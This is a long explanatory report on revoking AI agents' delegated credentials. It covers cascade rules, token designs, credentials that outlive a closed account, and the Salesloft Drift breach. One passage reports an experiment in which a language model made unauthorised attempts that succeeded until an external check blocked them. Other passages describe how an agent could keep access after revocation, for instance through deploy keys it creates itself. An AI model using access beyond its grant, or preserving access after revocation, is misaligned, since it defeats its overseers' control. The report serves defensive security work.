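No live agents or services took part. Nothing in this scenario was random, so all ten runs gave the same numbers. These are more a check of the arithmetic than evidence of how real systems behave. The 120-fold difference between 6,000 and 50 follows from the chosen settings. The prediction for checks at intervals uses a network delay of 1 tick, although the scenario specifies 5. With 5, the bound would be 2,800, and the result of 2,400 would be below it instead of matching it exactly.

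The use limit had no such advantage in a slower scenario, where ten agents in a delegation chain each had a 50% chance of acting in any tick. It allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised calls, compared with 29.9 for a time limit and 14.9 for immediate notices. In a third scenario, the use limit allowed 16 calls and the time limit 2,951, but the time limit could not have taken effect because the credentials lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300.

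A 50-use limit lets Dana's agent make at most 50 calls with each permission. If it has separate permissions to search mail, read customer records and edit them, it can make up to 150 calls in total. Parakhin warns that the limit doesn't control what those calls do, and an attacker could use all 50 on the most damaging action available. A lower limit for editing than for reading would reduce the possible damage.

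An agent using a permission at full speed would also have to renew it every five seconds, so 2% of its calls would involve an extra request. With a limit of 10 calls, this rises to 10%. The service, or a gateway in front of it, has to count the calls, because an agent under an attacker's control can't be trusted to stop at 50. If several servers accept the same credential, they need a shared count.

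A use limit alone is a poor choice for a slow agent. A job that makes one call a night could keep using its credential for 50 nights after revocation. Adding an expiry time solves this, because the agent loses access when it reaches either limit. Parakhin advises against relying on time limits for agents that make more than about 10 calls a second, which is roughly the speed of Dana's agent.

### When a service can't check

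When a service can't check whether an agent's access has been revoked, it has to either allow the request (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). Deochake claims that OAuth token lookup fails open when the server is unreachable, but Richer's standard doesn't require that. Looker and colleagues recommend refusing a token if any step in checking its status fails.

Suppose 1,000 agents each make 10 calls a second to the customer database, the company has just revoked one of them, and the lookup service fails for an hour. If the database allows every request, the revoked agent can make 36,000 calls. If it refuses every request, the other 999 agents lose almost 36 million calls. Refusing is then the better choice only if an unauthorised call does more than 999 times as much harm as a refused legitimate one. Reading a product description wouldn't do that much harm, but deleting a customer's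 records could, especially since many of the refused agents can try again later.

The calculation assumes that the outage is unrelated to the revocation, but an attacker who controls a revoked agent has a reason to cause one. If the database fails open, the attacker can restore the agent's access by blocking the database's connection to the authorization server. The prototype in *Sovereign Execution Broker* fails closed to prevent this. In a simulated network failure, it began refusing all requests once its five-second cache had expired.

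He and Yu's broker refuses high-consequence actions, such as changing a firewall or exporting logs, if it can't get current revocation information. This rule doesn't extend to low-risk actions, such as restarting a service that stores no data. He and Yu also require brokers to limit how long they keep old revocation information and to record which version they used for each decision, so that after an outage investigators can find the calls that a broker allowed on outdated information.

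A service can also allow requests for a short time and then refuse them. Deochake acknowledges that an outage in heartbeat delivery would stop legitimate agents after 40 seconds, which is too soon for some critical work, and offers a grace period. Six extra intervals would extend the window to 100 seconds and let Dana's agent make up to about 1,000 calls. The parent can instead prepare heartbeats in advance, but its children may then keep their access until the last one expires. Preparing ten minutes of heartbeats would allow at least 6,000 calls after the parent stops.

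Partial failures are easier to tolerate. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, the service refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced this to 0.01% without lengthening the window, so a company can try a second route before accepting a longer grace period.

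## Which other agents should lose access when one grant is withdrawn?

Quick revocation is useful only if it reaches the right agents. Dana's agent may have passed some of her access to other agents, which may have passed it on again. Revocation that follows these grants from agent to agent is called a cascade, and it needs a rule for where to stop.

Suppose Dana's agent has let a report agent read customer records, and the report agent has passed that access to a mapping agent at another company. The research sub-agent, which works for both Dana and Lee, uses a chart agent. The delegation graph for reading customer records then looks like this:

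```
company --> Dana --> Dana's agent --> report agent --> mapping agent
   |                      |                            (another company)
   |                      v
   +------> Lee ---> research sub-agent --> chart agent
```

Dana's employer owns the database, so the employer is the root of the graph, the source of all authority. An agent has permission if a path of arrows leads to it from the root. When Dana leaves, the company removes the arrow that leads to her. Her agent, the report agent and the mapping agent should lose access because every path to them went through Dana. The research sub-agent and the chart agent should keep theirs because a path still reaches them through Lee.

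| Rule | Agents that lose access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything below Dana | All five | The research sub-agent and the chart agent lose access that Lee still authorises |
| Remove everything below Dana, but only inside the company | All except the mapping agent | The same, and the mapping agent keeps access it should lose |
| Remove every agent with no remaining path from the root | Dana's agent, the report agent and the mapping agent | Correct |

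Each permission needs its own graph. If Lee lets the sub-agent read only European customers' records, the graph for other customers' records has no arrow from Lee, so the sub-agent should keep running but lose access to those other records. It should also replace any token it got through Dana's agent with one from Lee.

### Recursive revocation in databases

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how System R, an IBM research database, let users share their tables and let recipients share them further. After a grant was revoked, the system's records were supposed to look as if nobody had ever made it. If the company had never given Dana access, her grant to her agent would have failed, and so would her agent's grant to the report agent, but Lee's grant would have succeeded. Revocation therefore has to be recursive, continuing down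 the graph until it reaches a person or agent with an independent source of access.

When a grant is withdrawn, an agent should keep its access only if a path of grants still connects it to the root. Griffiths and Wade showed that checking only whether the agent still has a grant from somebody fails if the graph contains a loop. Suppose the report agent grants access back to Dana's agent. When Dana withdraws her grant, the two agents still have grants from each other, so both would pass that check even though neither has a path from the root.

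System R caught such loops by giving every grant a timestamp. When a user lost a grant, the database found the earliest remaining grant that let the user pass on the same privilege. It revoked everything the user had passed on before that time, then did the same for each affected recipient. For example:

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 5 | Dana to her agent |
| 10 | Dana's agent to the report agent |
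| 15 | The report agent back to Dana's agent |
| 20 | Dana's agent to a backup agent |

Dana withdraws her grant at time 25. Her agent's earliest remaining grant is now from time 15, so the database revokes the access her agent passed to the report agent at time 10 but leaves its later grant to the backup agent in place. The report agent now has no source of access, so the database also revokes the grant it made to Dana's agent at time 15. Dana's agent then has no access left, so the database revokes the backup agent's access as well.

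### Why the order of grants matters

The timestamps also affect graphs without loops. Suppose Dana gives her agent permission to delete records at time 20, her agent passes it to the report agent at 25, and Lee gives Dana's agent the same permission at 30. If Dana withdraws her grant at 35, System R's rule removes the report agent's permission, because without Dana's grant her agent would not have had the permission at 25. If Lee had granted it at 22, the report agent would have kept its permission.

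These times don't matter under a rule that requires only a path from the root. The path from Lee through Dana's agent to the report agent exists in both cases, so the report agent keeps its permission. A company has to choose between the two rules, because they can lead to different results for the same arrows.

Griffiths and Wade saw a drawback in their own rule. Dana can't predict whether the report agent will lose access, because that depends on when Lee made a grant she may not know about. They proposed optional labels. If Dana labels her grant "quarterly report" and her agent passes the permission on under that label, withdrawing her grant also removes the report agent's labelled grant, even if Dana's agent still has an unlabelled grant from Lee. Labels suit agents that do separate jobs for several people, because each label records whose authority a delegation used.

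The original mechanism also handled repeated grants badly. If one user gave another the same privilege twice, System R kept only the earlier timestamp. In 1978, Ronald Fagin showed that this could take away access that a user should have kept. The problem can arise like this:

1. Dana gives her agent access at time 10, and the agent passes it to the report agent at 15.
2. Lee gives Dana's agent the same access at 20.
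3. Dana's agent repeats its grant to the report agent at 25, and the database ignores the repetition.
4. Dana withdraws her grant, and the database revokes the report agent's access because the only recorded grant to it came before Lee's.

If Dana had never made her grant, the grant at time 25 would still have worked, so the report agent should keep its access. Fagin corrected the mechanism by storing repeated grants separately, and proved the modified version correct. The same mistake is easy to make with agents, which may delegate to the same sub-agent every time they run. A developer who keeps only one log entry for each pair of agents may delete the entry needed later to decide whether an agent keeps its access.

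### Different reasons for revoking

The person withdrawing access doesn't always want recursive revocation. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a form of revocation that doesn't cascade. Hagström and colleagues (2001) classified types of revocation by three choices, and *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) turned that classification into executable rules.

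| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Who else is affected | Local: only the named recipient | Global: also those who depend on that recipient |
| Grants the recipient has from others | Weak: keep them | Strong: remove those from people who depend on the person revoking |
| What happens to the grant | Delete it | Block it with a "negative" grant, which someone can lift later |

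Together these make eight kinds of revocation. Suppose Dana replaces her agent with a newer one but wants the report agent to keep working. A weak local deletion removes her grant to the old agent and the grants that agent made, then reissues the old agent's grants in Dana's name. If an attacker had taken over the old agent, Dana should choose a global revocation, because the attacker could have chosen some of the recipients. For a two-day suspension, a negative grant is more convenient than a deletion because the original grants remain on record.

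Cramer and colleagues suggest keeping the permissions that an employee gave to others when that employee changes jobs, and deleting them if the employee abused their position. Keeping them makes sense if Dana was a manager who gave colleagues access for their own work, but not if she gave it to agents that act for her, because they use her authority. A local revocation could keep such an agent running by reissuing its grant in the company's name, but someone would first have to decide who should be responsible for the agent.

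Even carefully defined rules can give strange results when two events happen close together. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, by Cramer and Casini, describes a case in which user A has authorised both B and C. A is about to perform a strong global deletion of B's rights, and B is about to give C a permission that C already has. C keeps access if A acts first but loses it if B does, even though A authorised C directly and never meant to revoke that. Agents can delegate many times a second, so a company using such a rule could get different results depending on which request arrived first.

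Cramer and Casini also found the combination of "weak" and "negative" contradictory, because a weak revocation leaves other people's grants in place while a negative one is supposed to override them. They write down the properties that revocation should have, then check each set of rules against them. The same check would help designers of agent software, who could test what happens when a delegation and a revocation arrive in either order.

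### An exact rule for one withdrawn grant

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, apply the path rule to networks of agents. Let G be the delegation graph and e the arrow that someone withdraws. The agents that should lose access are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of people and agents with a path from the root. The backslash means "except", so G \ {e} is the graph without the withdrawn arrow. In Dana's case, reach(G) contains both people and all five agents. Without the company's arrow to Dana, only Lee, the research sub-agent and the chart agent are still reachable. The difference is Dana, her agent, the report agent and the mapping agent.

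The proof relies on the fact that an agent is in this set exactly when every path to it uses e. If an agent had a path before the withdrawal and has none afterwards, every path must have used e. Conversely, if every path used e, removing e leaves the agent with none. A computer can find the set by searching the graph twice, once with e and once without it. On generated graphs of up to 2,000 agents, this took about two milliseconds.

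If Dana's agent withdraws only its own grant to the research sub-agent, the set is empty, because the sub-agent can still read the records through Lee. But the sub-agent may no longer read them for Dana's work. The formula determines only which agents keep a permission, so a system that also restricts whose work they can use it for has to check that separately.

### Two withdrawals at once

Suppose the company withdraws Dana's and Lee's access on the same day. One server works out the effect of removing Dana and finds that the research sub-agent still has a path through Lee. Another does the same for Lee and finds a path through Dana. Neither removes the sub-agent, although it has no path left once both grants are gone.

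Combining the two answers doesn't help, because neither list includes the sub-agent. The system has to remove all the withdrawn arrows, R, before it searches the graph:

T(R, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

Processing the withdrawals one after the other also works, provided the second calculation uses the graph as updated by the first. The error occurs when both calculations start from the same old copy of the graph, which is likely when several servers respond to an incident in parallel.

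Liu and colleagues tested how often this happens in 200 random graphs of 80 agents. They chose nearly 40,000 sets of two to four arrows leading into agents with several sources of authority. On average, adding up the separate answers missed at least one agent in 21% of a graph's sets. Most errors were small, and the largest missed five agents. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the graphs. A company can avoid these errors by handling the withdrawals as one batch.

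### Reaching an agent at another company

The mapping agent's company can't see the rest of Dana's graph, so it needs evidence that the agent should lose access. In VERA, the company responsible for the giver signs each arrow, and the company responsible for the recipient signs a complete list of the arrows leading to that recipient. Another signed list names every agent that had permission before the revocation.

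The evidence then has to cover every agent on that list. For each agent that keeps access, it includes a path of valid grants from the root. For each agent that loses access, it includes the complete list of incoming grants, so the other company can check that none still connects the agent to the root. Without the complete lists, someone could leave out Lee's grant and make the research sub-agent appear to have lost its last path. Liu and colleagues tried 40 forgeries of this kind, and their software rejected them all.

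This evidence still has to be delivered. If the revocation never reaches the mapping agent's company, the mapping agent can keep working from an old graph that was once correct. A company can also defeat the check by signing an incomplete list of grants as complete.

### How well has VERA been tested?

Liu and colleagues recorded 500 runs of sample workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and turned the handoffs into delegation graphs. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of individual grants under different rules.

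In 320 of the 1,960 withdrawals, the affected agent had another source of authority. VERA's rule preserved the agent's access every time, while a simpler rule that removed everything below the withdrawn grant cut it off every time. The simpler rule gave the correct answer in 35.7% of all withdrawals. A cascade that stopped at the company's boundary was correct in 49.0%, but it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where an agent at another company should have lost access.

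The 320 successes show only that the software implements the rule correctly, because the rule is defined to preserve agents that have another path. The 500 runs came from 25 combinations of workflow and input. Each combination produced the same outcome in all 20 of its runs, so the 320 successes represent only 16 distinct cases. Eighteen of the 25 combinations came from a single customer-support scenario. The researchers designed the workflows, so the results can't show how often real companies share agents in this way.

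Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow diagrams from 28 third-party LangGraph applications, and 31 of the diagrams had a step that could be reached from more than one other step. They could replay withdrawals in only 18, because the other 29 contained loops. In those 18, removing everything downstream was wrong for 54.9% of the arrows. But the arrows show how a program moves from one step to the next, which can happen without passing on any authority. The diagrams suggest that shared agents are common, but they don't show how often a real revocation would go wrong.

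### When an agent needs several grants at once

Under VERA's formula, any one path is enough to keep access. That works for the research sub-agent, which can read customer records on either Dana's authority or Lee's, but not for an export of customer records that needs approval from both Dana and a privacy officer. If Dana withdraws her approval, the privacy officer's path remains, so the formula would wrongly let the export continue.

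Zhu and Wang handle both cases by treating each independent source of authority as a separate root and listing the minimal sufficient sets of roots. A set is sufficient if its members can together authorise the action, and minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient.

| Policy | Minimal sufficient sets | If Dana's authority ends |
|---|---|---|
| Dana or Lee can authorise the work | {Dana}, {Lee} | It can continue under Lee |
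| Dana and the privacy officer must both approve | {Dana, privacy officer} | It must stop |
| Dana and the privacy officer together, or Lee alone | {Dana, privacy officer}, {Lee} | It can continue under Lee |

When a root loses its authority, the system deletes every set that contains it. If no set remains, the agent must lose the permission. A list of everyone who contributed authority wouldn't be enough, because "Dana, privacy officer, Lee" could describe any of several policies.

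Zhu and Wang's protocol also records which set the agent is using. Suppose the research sub-agent began a task under Dana's authority and Lee could have authorised the same task. If the task just carried on, work begun under Dana's authority would continue under Lee's name without anyone checking it. The protocol therefore requires a new authorisation decision based on a set that excludes Dana. In one indivisible step, the system switches the task to that set, keeps the operation unchanged and issues a receipt. The switch doesn't automatically extend to the chart agent, which needs its own receipt unless the same step covers it. Requests already queued need separate treatment.

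The lists can become long. If any five of ten managers can approve an action, there are 252 minimal sets of approvals. A system can store "any five of these ten" as a rule and evaluate it when needed, but it still needs a record of which approvals each task used.

### What history must a system keep?

A list of who has access today isn't enough to determine who should have it after a grant is withdrawn. *ResidualAuth* proves this by comparing histories that lead to the same current access. In the first history, a company authorises Dana's agent, which authorises the report agent. In the second, the company also authorises the report agent directly. Both histories give the two agents the same access and produce the same table of who can reach whom through the graph of grants. But if the company withdraws its grant to Dana's agent, the report agent should lose access only in the first history.

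The number of such histories grows quickly. Take a chain in which the company authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and so on up to agent N. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts that skip at least one agent in the chain. Adding any combination of them leaves everybody's current access unchanged, but every shortcut can matter later, because someone may withdraw all the other grants to the agent it leads to. To give the right answer after any series of changes, a system therefore needs at least

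N(N − 1)/2 bits for each permission

With 10 agents, that is 45 bits, enough to distinguish about 35 trillion histories that look the same today. The history takes little space to store. For 100 agents, the minimum is 4,950 bits, or about 620 bytes, and storing every possible arrow as a yes or no takes 10,000 bits. But a company that has thrown the history away can't recover it from its current access list.

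A system can keep less history if each agent is allowed only one direct source of authority. But it would then have to refuse Lee's grant to the research sub-agent, or make Lee use a separate copy of the agent. This limit could be reasonable for sensitive work because it makes revocation easier to predict.

*ResidualAuth* also shows what happens if a system keeps only a summary. Suppose there are m optional grants, each as likely to exist as not, and the summary preserves b bits of information about them. If a later decision depends on one of these grants chosen at random, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

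h⁻¹(1 − b/m), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The function h measures uncertainty in bits, and the formula uses its inverse for error rates up to one half. A summary that preserves half the information will be wrong at least 11% of the time. A more capable model can't do better, because the summary lacks the information it would need.

The paper's experiments tested whether language models could keep track of the history themselves. The models read invented sequences of grants and revocations, then decided whether an agent could act. The tests came in pairs with the same current access but opposite correct answers, and a model scored only if it got both right. When given the exact record, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 got 94 and 88 of 96 pairs right. When they had to maintain their own notes as events arrived, they got 57 and 61 right. The exact record would have fit in the space allowed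 for notes. Some notes kept a grant but lost the earlier grant it depended on.

In another test, Qwen3.6 made eight unauthorised attempts when its decisions took effect directly, and all eight succeeded. In a separate run it again made eight, but a program that checked each attempt against the trusted record blocked them all. The tests were small and synthetic and covered few models, so the scores may not apply to newer ones. The experiments support keeping the delegation record outside the model, where an enforcement point can consult it, rather than relying on an agent's memory of who authorised what.

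### Tokens that agents can narrow themselves

A company can use these rules only if it can draw the graph, but some tokens let an agent delegate without telling the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces one such token, the macaroon. Its holder can add restrictions and pass on the narrower version without involving the issuing service, which saves time and lets the holder delegate while the service is unreachable.

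A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions and a signature. The service calculates the first signature from a secret key K. Each new restriction then uses the previous signature as its key:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "European customers only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "read only")
```

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key and a message into a short code. It isn't feasible to work out the key from the code. Dana's agent might hold the macaroon with signature s0 and give the report agent a version with s1. The report agent can add "read only" and give the result to the mapping agent. It can't remove "European customers only", because that would require s0 and its macaroon contains only s1. When the mapping agent makes a request, the database starts from K, recalculates the chain and checks that the request meets both restrictions.

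The database can't detect the narrower tokens until someone uses them. An OAuth authorization server can record which tokens share a grant. When an application requests that one of them be revoked, the server can cancel the others too, as the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues allows. No such record exists for a macaroon that the report agent made on its own, so the company can't list its holders, count its copies or draw the missing part of the graph.

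Ending access for every descendant is easier than listing them. They all contain the original identifier, so the database can reject them all at once by refusing that identifier. But this also cuts off any branch that should keep access. It doesn't affect a token that Lee obtained separately, because that token has a different identifier.

Dana's agent can also add a restriction to its token that requires fresh proof from another service, for example that Dana still works for the company. Every token made from the restricted one inherits this requirement. When Dana leaves, the service stops issuing proofs and all of these tokens lose access, even though nobody knows where they are. Heartbeat-bound credentials rely on a similar idea. The agent has to add the restriction before it passes the token on, because it can't change a copy that someone else already has.

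### What revocation identifiers can repair

Biscuit, a similar kind of token, makes it possible to revoke one branch. A Biscuit token consists of blocks, and a holder narrows it by adding another. According to the library's documentation on docs.rs, every block has its own revocation identifier, which is unique even if two tokens have the same contents. If Dana's agent starts with one token and the agents below it add blocks, they hold these identifiers:

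```
Dana's agent          r0
report agent          r0  r1
mapping agent         r0  r1  r2
research sub-agent    r0  r3
```

If the database refuses any token that contains r1, the report agent and the mapping agent lose access, while Dana's agent and the research sub-agent keep theirs. If it refuses any token that contains r0, all four lose access. The database doesn't need a record of the mapping agent, because that agent's token includes the identifiers of the earlier blocks.

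Macaroons can support something similar. Storj's *Access revocation* (2020), a design for a cloud storage service, calls a hash of part of a macaroon a "tail". A service recalculates every tail in the chain when it checks a macaroon, so it can compare each one with a list of revoked tails.

Someone has to know which identifier to revoke. The database's issuer created r0, but it may never have seen r2 if the mapping agent hasn't used its token yet. The company could ask the report agent for r2, but it couldn't rely on the answer if the report agent is the one it suspects. The company would then have to revoke r1 or r0, and more agents would lose access. Agents could instead report each new identifier to a register as they delegate, but this gives up some of the independence that makes these tokens attractive.

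Revoking an identifier also can't cut off just one of two agents that hold exact copies of the same token. If the report agent shares its token without adding a block, both copies contain r0 and r1, so revoking one revokes the other. Revoking r2 also doesn't stop the report agent from making the mapping agent a new token with a new identifier. To prevent this, a company has to revoke the report agent's own token or refuse requests from the mapping agent by name.

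When one person's grant is revoked, an agent shared with someone else may have to replace tokens it made for other agents. Suppose the research sub-agent has tokens from both Dana and Lee, and used Dana's to make one for the chart agent. Revoking r0 leaves Lee's token valid, so the sub-agent keeps the access that token gives it. The chart agent's token stops working, even though the delegation graph still has a path to it through Lee. To restore the chart agent's access, the sub-agent has to make it a new token from Lee's, and should do so only if Lee's grant allows that delegation.

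## Where does revocation miss access?

Suppose Dana has left, and her company has disabled her account and run a command that removed every grant in the delegation graph. Her agent may still have access if nobody recorded one of its credentials, a service kept a consent after her account closed, the agent created new credentials, another company holds its tokens, it shares a key with other agents, or someone restored or copied it.

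### Credentials nobody recorded

A revocation command misses any credential that isn't on its list, such as the API key on Dana's machine. It can also miss app authorisations on GitHub, where developers store code and many coding agents work. When a user connects an app while signed in through their company, GitHub automatically authorises the app for the company's protected resources, according to an April 2026 GitHub reference. Neither the user nor an administrator can see this authorisation on GitHub's website, and the API that lists authorisations omits it.

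GitHub's November 2026 documentation describes an overview, which investigators can export, of the credentials that can access a company's resources. Before relying on it, a company should connect a test app and check whether the app appears there.

A company can also list all its credentials without knowing where every copy is. Cloudflare (2025), which provides network and security services for websites, found 104 of its own API tokens in customer-support records that a thief had copied. Some customers had pasted tokens into messages while asking for help, although Cloudflare doesn't ask for them. Its staff wrote tools to scan for strings with the format or randomness of a token.

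An agent's notes and logs need the same kind of search, because an agent may copy a key into them while working. Anyone who has the value of a GitHub user token can, for most kinds, submit it for revocation without signing in. A security team that finds such a token in an agent's notes can cancel it without working out whose it is. GitHub also cancels personal access tokens, which users create for their own scripts and tools, after a year without use. But a forgotten job that runs every night keeps using its token, so this rule would never cancel it.

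### Consents that survive a closed account

When Dana's account closes, each service has to separate her credentials from the company's. Slack, a workplace messaging service, does this by token type. According to Slack's *Tokens*, a user token lets an app act as a particular member, while a bot token belongs to the app. When a company deactivates a member, Slack revokes that member's API tokens, but bot users and incoming webhooks, which are web addresses that post messages to a channel, stay active.

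Slack deliberately lets bot tokens keep working after the account of the person who installed the app closes. *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) recommends them for long-running automation because an app that relies entirely on user tokens breaks when the user's account closes. If Dana installed an agent for the sales team, the team will want it to keep running after she leaves. If she installed it for herself, it can still read the channels she added it to, and Slack can't tell from the token whom the agent was for.

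Slack can also remove too much access. According to the University of Michigan's *Slack* support page, when a workspace administrator leaves, the apps that person installed stop working, and Slack doesn't warn the remaining members. The university suggests having one administrator install every app or keeping a separate record of who installed what. The record is safer, because if one administrator installs every app, that person's departure could stop them all. On its own help page, Slack says only that some apps stop, so a company should test the apps it depends on.

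A GitHub deploy key gives a server access to one repository, which holds a project's code. GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* states that these keys have no expiry date and stay active after the person who created them loses access to the repository. A key with write access can do anything an organisation member with administrator access to the repository can.

| What Dana set up | After her company closes her account | What ends it |
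|---|---|---|
| Slack agent with a user token | Loses access | Closing her account |
| Slack agent with a bot token | Usually keeps access | Removing the app |
| Slack incoming webhook | Keeps working | Removing the webhook |
| GitHub deploy key | Keeps working | Deleting the key from the repository |
| GitHub App installed for the company | Keeps working | Uninstalling the app |
| Refresh token for the customer database | Depends on whether the database checks her account | Ending the grant in the database |

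Changing Dana's password may not end the access she has granted. Google's developer documentation has long listed a password change as ending a refresh token only if the token includes Gmail permissions, so an agent could lose access to her mail but keep access to her files. In Microsoft's Entra, refresh tokens for applications that run on a server have also survived password resets until someone revoked them, and many agents run on their makers' servers. Providers can change these defaults, so a company should check them with a test account.

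Slack's workflow tokens have a safer default. A workflow can use the channel access of the person who started it, but Slack revokes its token when the step finishes or after 15 minutes, whichever comes first, so there is no leftover token to find when that person leaves.

Websites had a similar problem before agents did. Ghasemisharif and colleagues (*O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*, 2018) studied what happens when an attacker takes over an account that someone uses to sign in to other sites. They tried their attacks on 95 major web and mobile services and showed that an attacker could keep control of the connected accounts for a long time. Most services gave victims no adequate way to remove the intruder. Each service ran its own session, so recovering the original account didn't necessarily end the attacker's sessions on other services.

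A proposed extension to OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, would revoke access to all the connected accounts together. CAEP has since given identity providers a standard message for ending sessions, but the message may not end an agent's grants.

### Credentials the agent created

An agent can use one credential to create another. If Dana's agent may administer a repository, it can add a deploy key and use that key after losing its original token. Whether the key survives depends on how the agent signed in, as GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys* explains:

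| What the agent used to create the deploy key | What someone does later | Deploy key |
|---|---|---|
| Personal access token | Deletes the token | Deleted |
| Personal access token | Regenerates the token | Survives |
| OAuth app token | Revokes the token | Deleted |
| GitHub App token for a user | Revokes the token | Survives |
| GitHub App token for an installation | Uninstalls the app | Survives |

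GitHub recommends GitHub Apps over deploy keys because companies can control apps more precisely, but any deploy keys an app creates keep working after the app is uninstalled. An administrator who uninstalls a suspect agent may therefore leave it a way in, even though it no longer appears on the settings page. Similarly, when an organisation's owner revokes a member's fine-grained personal access token, any SSH keys created with the token keep working.

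GitHub's emergency command also misses some credentials. At companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts, an owner can use it to delete every member's tokens and SSH keys at once. According to GitHub, the command doesn't affect app installation tokens or the temporary tokens that GitHub's automation service gives each job. It deletes a deploy key only if someone created the key with a personal access token or OAuth app token that the command also deletes.

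The command works through members in batches, so it can delete a replacement token that someone creates before it finishes. GitHub warns that restoring everything afterwards could take months. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced a narrower version in August, which lets an owner delete all personal access tokens, for example, but keep SSH keys. The narrower version is less disruptive, but it doesn't cover the credentials that the original command misses.

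A company can look for deploy keys by checking every repository that Dana's agent could administer. GitHub's interface lists each key with the account that added it, the date it was added and when it was last used. In an emergency, an organisation's owner can disable all deploy keys at once. It is simpler to prevent the agent from creating them, which requires write access to a repository's administration settings. An agent that only edits code doesn't need that permission.

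### The Salesloft Drift breach

If Dana connects another company's agent to her mail, that company stores her refresh token on its own servers. A thief who breaks into those servers can use the token without touching Dana's computer or her employer's systems. In August 2025, this happened to many customers of Drift, an AI agent that chats with visitors on companies' websites.

Salesloft, which owned Drift, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. The attacker didn't need to trick Drift's language model, because the tokens behind it were enough. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, describe the campaign for Google's threat intelligence team. Their report, Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Cloudflare's account and Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) give these dates:

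| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder has access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| Between then and early August | The intruder takes customers' OAuth tokens from Drift's AWS environment |
| 8 August | First known theft of Salesforce data |
| 9 August | The intruder reads email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 12 to 17 August | The intruder explores and copies Cloudflare's support cases |
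| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesloft posts a notice |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 27 August | Salesloft warns that the breach could affect every Drift integration |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of Drift Email tokens and announces that it has revoked them |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |
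| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Salesloft's published findings don't give an exact date for the theft of the tokens, but they show that the intruder prepared other ways in. While in Salesloft's GitHub account, the intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Cancelling whichever credential first let the intruder in would not by itself have removed the guest user.

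By 18 August, the intruder had exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for AWS keys, passwords and other credentials. Google's team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

At Cloudflare, the intruder logged in on the evening of 12 August and spent parts of the next few days learning how the support system worked. The main export, on 17 August, took just over three minutes. The intruder then deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

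Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce three days later. This prevented further theft with those tokens from any customer, including those who didn't yet know about the breach. But it came too late to prevent the theft from Cloudflare, which saw no activity from the intruder after 17 August.

The first revocation also covered too little. Salesloft initially told customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them. Eight days later, Google announced that it had revoked the stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection to customers' mail. Larsen and colleagues date the known use of those tokens to 9 August, so there is no evidence that the delay led to more theft, but it left the thief with credentials that could still have worked.

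Salesloft could handle Drift's OAuth connections centrally, but where customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, only they could revoke those keys, at the service that issued each one. Salesloft told customers where to find a list of their connections in Drift's settings, then directed them to each provider.

Salesloft's first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. That would have put new tokens into a system that investigators hadn't yet examined. Salesforce later disabled the connection while the investigation continued, and Salesloft took the whole product offline on 5 September. No published account indicates that the intruder stole any of the new tokens, but a company should secure the place where it keeps tokens before asking anyone to issue more.

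Revoking Drift's tokens couldn't cancel the other credentials in the stolen data. The 104 Cloudflare tokens had no connection to Drift, so they kept working until Cloudflare found and replaced them between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the main export. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of them. Its customers also had to replace any passwords or keys they had put in support messages, and learned this on 2 September, 16 days after the export.

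In November 2025, Salesforce revoked the tokens of another connected product, Gainsight, after detecting suspicious access. teiss, a cybersecurity publication, reports that the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have used secrets stolen in the Drift breach to reach 285 more Salesforce accounts. If the claim is true, some of those secrets were still useful about three months after Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens.

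Customers could have limited the damage without waiting for Salesloft. Drift's legitimate traffic came from a published set of IP addresses, and the intruder used others, so restricting connections by address, as Cloudflare now recommends, would have made the stolen tokens much harder to use. A customer can also cut off an outside agent from the customer's own systems, even if the agent's maker is slow to respond. Cloudflare did this from 25 August by disabling Drift's user account and revoking its client credentials. However, the customer has to know there is a problem first.

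### Context.ai and Vercel

In 2026, an attacker used a stolen token to access a company that wasn't a customer of Context.ai, the agent's maker. Context.ai had offered a consumer product, AI Office Suite, whose agents could act in users' other applications. In its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai reports detecting an intruder in its AWS environment in March. It hired investigators, informed one customer and shut down both the environment and the product.

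In April, Context.ai concluded from information from Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. The intruder appeared to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for AI Office Suite with a work account and chosen "Allow All" for permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's settings seem to have let an employee grant such broad access.

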